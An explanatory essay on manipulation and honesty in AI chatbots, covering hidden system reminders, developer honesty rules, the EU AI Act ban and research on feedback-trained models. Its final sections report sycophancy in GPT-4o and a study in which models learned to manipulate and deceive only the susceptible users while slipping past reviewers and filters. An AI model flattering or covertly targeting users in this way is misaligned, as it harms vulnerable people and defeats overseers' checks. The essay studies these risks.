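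Anthropic changed the instructions for its chatbot Claude instead of the model. In late summer 2025, users discovered that the company was adding a reminder to their messages once a conversation became long. They couldn't see the text, but Claude sometimes mentioned or repeated it. Anthropic used the reminder to tell Claude not to praise ideas automatically, to watch for signs of mania, psychosis or a loss of contact with reality, and to raise any such concern openly. Users complained that Claude turned cold halfway through a novel or a work project, or questioned their mental health for no good reason.

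At the end of September, Anthropic published the standing instructions for a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They included a notice that the company may add reminders to the end of a person's message in long conversations, but not the wording of those reminders. As with ChatGPT, people could now learn that the practice existed, but could not easily tell when it was affecting them.

The system stated its concern openly, so the user could argue with it, but she couldn't see what had prompted it. If a friend says you seem to be losing touch with reality, you take them seriously partly because something you did must have alarmed them. Here the length of the conversation had triggered an instruction to look for signs of trouble, and a user who knew this could have judged better how seriously to take the remark.

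False alarms are likely to be common in any system of this kind. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the same proportion holds among people in long conversations, 7 in every 10,000 show such signs. A chatbot that expresses concern to all 7 and to 1 per cent of the others would also warn about 100 people by mistake, so only 7 of its 107 warnings would be correct. The proportion in very long conversations may be higher, and it may be worth worrying a hundred people to reach seven. But if the hundred don't know that the chatbot has been instructed to express concern, they are less able to tell the company what is going wrong.

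### What the developers' own rules allow

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie, even to be kind, and shouldn't create false impressions through true but misleading statements. It adds that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

The model applies this publicity test to itself, which Bok would have distrusted. Its judgment also depends on its training, so a company could produce a model that was comfortable disclosing its flattery. The flat rule against lying is stronger because it doesn't depend on what the model is comfortable disclosing. The constitution does let Claude choose what to emphasise and put things kindly, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone. If Claude were coaching the runner, it could mention her best week first, but it couldn't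 tell her that a figure of 3 per cent was 5 per cent.

OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times in 2025, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts or through selective emphasis. By default, the assistant also mustn't mislead users, either by stating something false or by leaving out something that would change their understanding. If the runner asks for help to keep going, the agenda is hers, and the coach can encourage her. It is less clear what the rule allows when she hasn't asked and the coach has only inferred that she would benefit.

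Under either set of rules, the runner could authorise a deception herself, for example by asking for a coach who exaggerates. Neither set clearly covers what the company does, as opposed to the model. Claude could be honest in a conversation that Anthropic had shaped with a hidden reminder, and ChatGPT could answer honestly after a switch that the user hadn't noticed.

The question of inferred needs is becoming more practical. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a personal assistant called Dawn that observes someone's computer use for at least four days and infers the motives behind it. Dawn inferred that one person writing a project report browsed social media to cope with difficult tasks, and it proposed splitting the report into small steps with scheduled breaks. Twelve participants rated 140 proposals for 35 tasks and judged Dawn's better than a baseline system's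 at addressing their underlying needs, and just as useful in the moment.

The participants saw each proposal and could reject it, so nothing about this was secret. But Zhao and colleagues also suggest using such inferences to arrange social media feeds. If someone tends to compare herself with her peers, a filter could move their boasts further down her feed. A company that did this without telling her might spare her some misery but also mislead her about how her friends were doing. It would know about her private life as a friend does, while having the reach of a dominant firm.

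Their results give a reason to let her check the inference. In a separate test with 174 ratings, people rated Dawn's insights much deeper than those of an earlier method, but somewhat less accurate on average (1.30 compared with 1.72, on a scale from −3 to 3). One participant thought some of Dawn's insights read as "dramatized". Zhao and colleagues recommend explicit consent and openness about how the inferences affect what the system does, and suggest letting people edit its proposals. These are recommendations for developers, and the technology doesn't enforce them.

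### The European ban

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulation outright. The ban applies only when all of these conditions hold:

- an AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones;
- the aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
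- as a result, they make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made;
- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Secret steering that benefits people can meet the first three conditions and still be legal under this article because it doesn't meet the fourth, significant harm. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people towards a healthier life and away from smoking. The Commission doesn't regard the temporary discomfort of quitting as significant harm.

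The ban probably wouldn't cover the fitness company either. If its programmers wrote a rule that adds two points to every beginner's improvement, the app may not count as an AI system, which under the Act has to infer how to produce its outputs. If a trained model chose how much to exaggerate for each runner, the Act would apply, and the ban would depend on whether significant harm was likely. A few wasted race entries wouldn't be enough, but serious injuries might be. The company couldn't obviously excuse those injuries by pointing to the runners it had helped, because the article refers to harm to a person and not to the average effect.

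The recitals of the EU AI Act, which explain how to read its articles, give serious damage to people's health or finances as examples of significant harm. They don't treat the loss of an informed choice as significant harm by itself. This focus on harm is easier to defend as law than as moral philosophy, because fines can reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover and a ban on all well-meant influence that people don't notice would be very hard to apply.

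Recital 29 adds that the ban shouldn't affect lawful medical practices, such as psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation, when they follow the relevant law and medical standards, for example on explicit consent from patients or their legal representatives. A robot that under-reports a patient's strength could therefore be lawful if she had agreed to it and her therapists met the required standards. A wellness app doesn't qualify for this exception just by calling its deceptive methods therapy.

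An influence that Article 5 doesn't prohibit may still break other laws. European consumer law prohibits companies from giving customers false information that is likely to change a decision such as whether to renew a subscription, even if the information causes no significant harm. It would be the more obvious law to use against the fitness company.

The rules give different answers for three things a company might do to keep a runner going:

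| Rule | Reporting 5 per cent when the truth is 3 | Mentioning her best week first | Switching her to a gentler model without notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander | No | Yes, but the company should say why unless that would spoil a good aim | The same |
| Anthropic's constitution | No, unless she has set up the pretence | Yes, if the overall picture isn't misleading | Not clearly covered |
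| OpenAI's Model Spec | No, unless she has set up the pretence | Yes, if it serves her request and not the model's own agenda | Not clearly covered |
| Article 5(1)(a) | Yes, unless significant harm is likely | Yes | Yes, unless it is deceptive and significant harm is likely |

### Can a system without intentions manipulate anyone?

The word "purposefully" in Article 5 raises a problem when nobody chose the technique. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, gives the example of software that shows visitors different versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that sells most. That version may confuse people or make cancelling tedious, though its owner only wanted an effective design and never looked at how it worked. If manipulation requires an intention to trick someone, nobody has manipulated these customers.

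Klenk's own definition doesn't require that intention. In the version from Klenk's earlier article, M acts manipulatively towards S when:

- M aims, by some method, to get S to do, think or feel something;
- M disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons there are for S to do, think or feel it.

Klenk first called such influence "careless". He later preferred "indifferent", since manipulators often plan carefully and are careless only about showing people reasons. The definition includes many people who mean well. *Interpersonal Manipulation* discusses a school cafeteria manager who displays healthy food prominently. The manager may be sure that the pupils have good reasons to eat it, but he chooses the position because it works, and would choose it whether or not it showed them those reasons. Klenk doesn't conclude that the manager acts wrongly, because he uses "manipulation"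 as a neutral description. He suspects that parents are often justified in manipulating young children.

To apply the definition to software, Klenk replaces a person's aim with a system's function. Suppose a recommender system's function is to hold people's attention, and it chooses videos because they do this, whether or not people have any reason to watch them. Under the definition, the system functions manipulatively even if it has no mind and its designers wish everybody well.

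Klenk suggests comparing what a system produces with what it would have produced if it had been designed to reveal reasons. He imagines a digital health assistant that reviews a user's recent purchases and tells her she should be ashamed of ordering a meal. An assistant designed to reveal reasons might have mentioned the salt in the meal and her blood pressure. The difference suggests that the system was designed or trained to get a result rather than to help her understand.

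Klenk accepts that the definition may count every generative AI system as manipulative, because such systems produce text without regard to whether it reveals reasons. It would then not help separate good uses from bad ones. The definition may also be too narrow. A chatbot could do what Anna did to Bob, giving true reasons for a conclusion and hiding the evidence against it. The definition might not count this as manipulative, because the chatbot would be revealing reasons.

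Klenk (2025) argues in *The Ethics of Generative AI* that a technology can matter morally without having intentions, because its design invites people to respond in certain ways. Generative AI invites them to treat its words as if somebody meant them. A user who knows she is talking to a machine may still find "I'm worried about you" as moving as if a friend had said it. The company is still responsible. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander held designers responsible for every outcome they could reasonably predict, and a company that lets software search for whatever works can predict that some of the results will be manipulative.

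### Systems scored on preferences they can change

Developers often train AI systems to do what people prefer, judged by their ratings or choices. This works less well if the system can also change what they prefer. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their model, a person's preferences at time *t* are θ_t, and these may depend on what the system did earlier. A developer can then score the system's actions over *T* steps in several ways, including:

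- by the person's preferences at each moment: R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₂) + … + R(a_T; θ_T);
- by the preferences she started with: R(a₁; θ₁) + R(a₂; θ₁) + … + R(a_T; θ₁);
- by the preferences she ended with: R(a₁; θ_T) + R(a₂; θ_T) + … + R(a_T; θ_T).

Suppose a coaching system gives a runner feedback for ten weeks, and she rates it each week. At first she rates accurate feedback at 6 and flattering feedback at 5, but after three weeks of flattery she has grown used to it and rates it at 9. Ten weeks of accurate feedback total 60 points, while ten weeks of flattery total 3 × 5 + 7 × 9 = 78. If the developer adds up her ratings as she gives them, a system trained to maximise the total would learn to flatter her, even if nobody intended it. Her ratings would also make the system look like a success.

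Judging by her original preferences reverses the result, because ten weeks of flattery are then worth only 50. But this also penalises changes that people would welcome. Someone who hates running at first and comes to love it through honest coaching would count as worse off for every week she ran. Judging by the preferences she ends with has the opposite fault of rewarding flattery, which would score 90, and relying on her later approval has the same weakness.

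A developer could also train the system to maximize only the current week's points. It would then choose accurate feedback, which earns 6 points at once instead of 5. That removes the reward for spending three weeks changing her taste, but it fails if she likes flattery from the start. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining a system's goal. Each either risked rewarding influence that people wouldn't want or made the system too cautious to be much use.

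In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The episode shows that training on users' approval can make a model more flattering, but not that the model changed what users wanted, since many people already like praise.

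In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on these ratings would wrongly conclude that the flattering chatbot served people better.

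A model can also learn to manipulate only the users who respond well to it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of these users responded well to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. In one setting, a model acting as a therapist encouraged harmful behaviour in the users who would reward it. A reviewer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss this. Because the users were simulated by language models, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens to people. Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out manipulative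 conversations. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.
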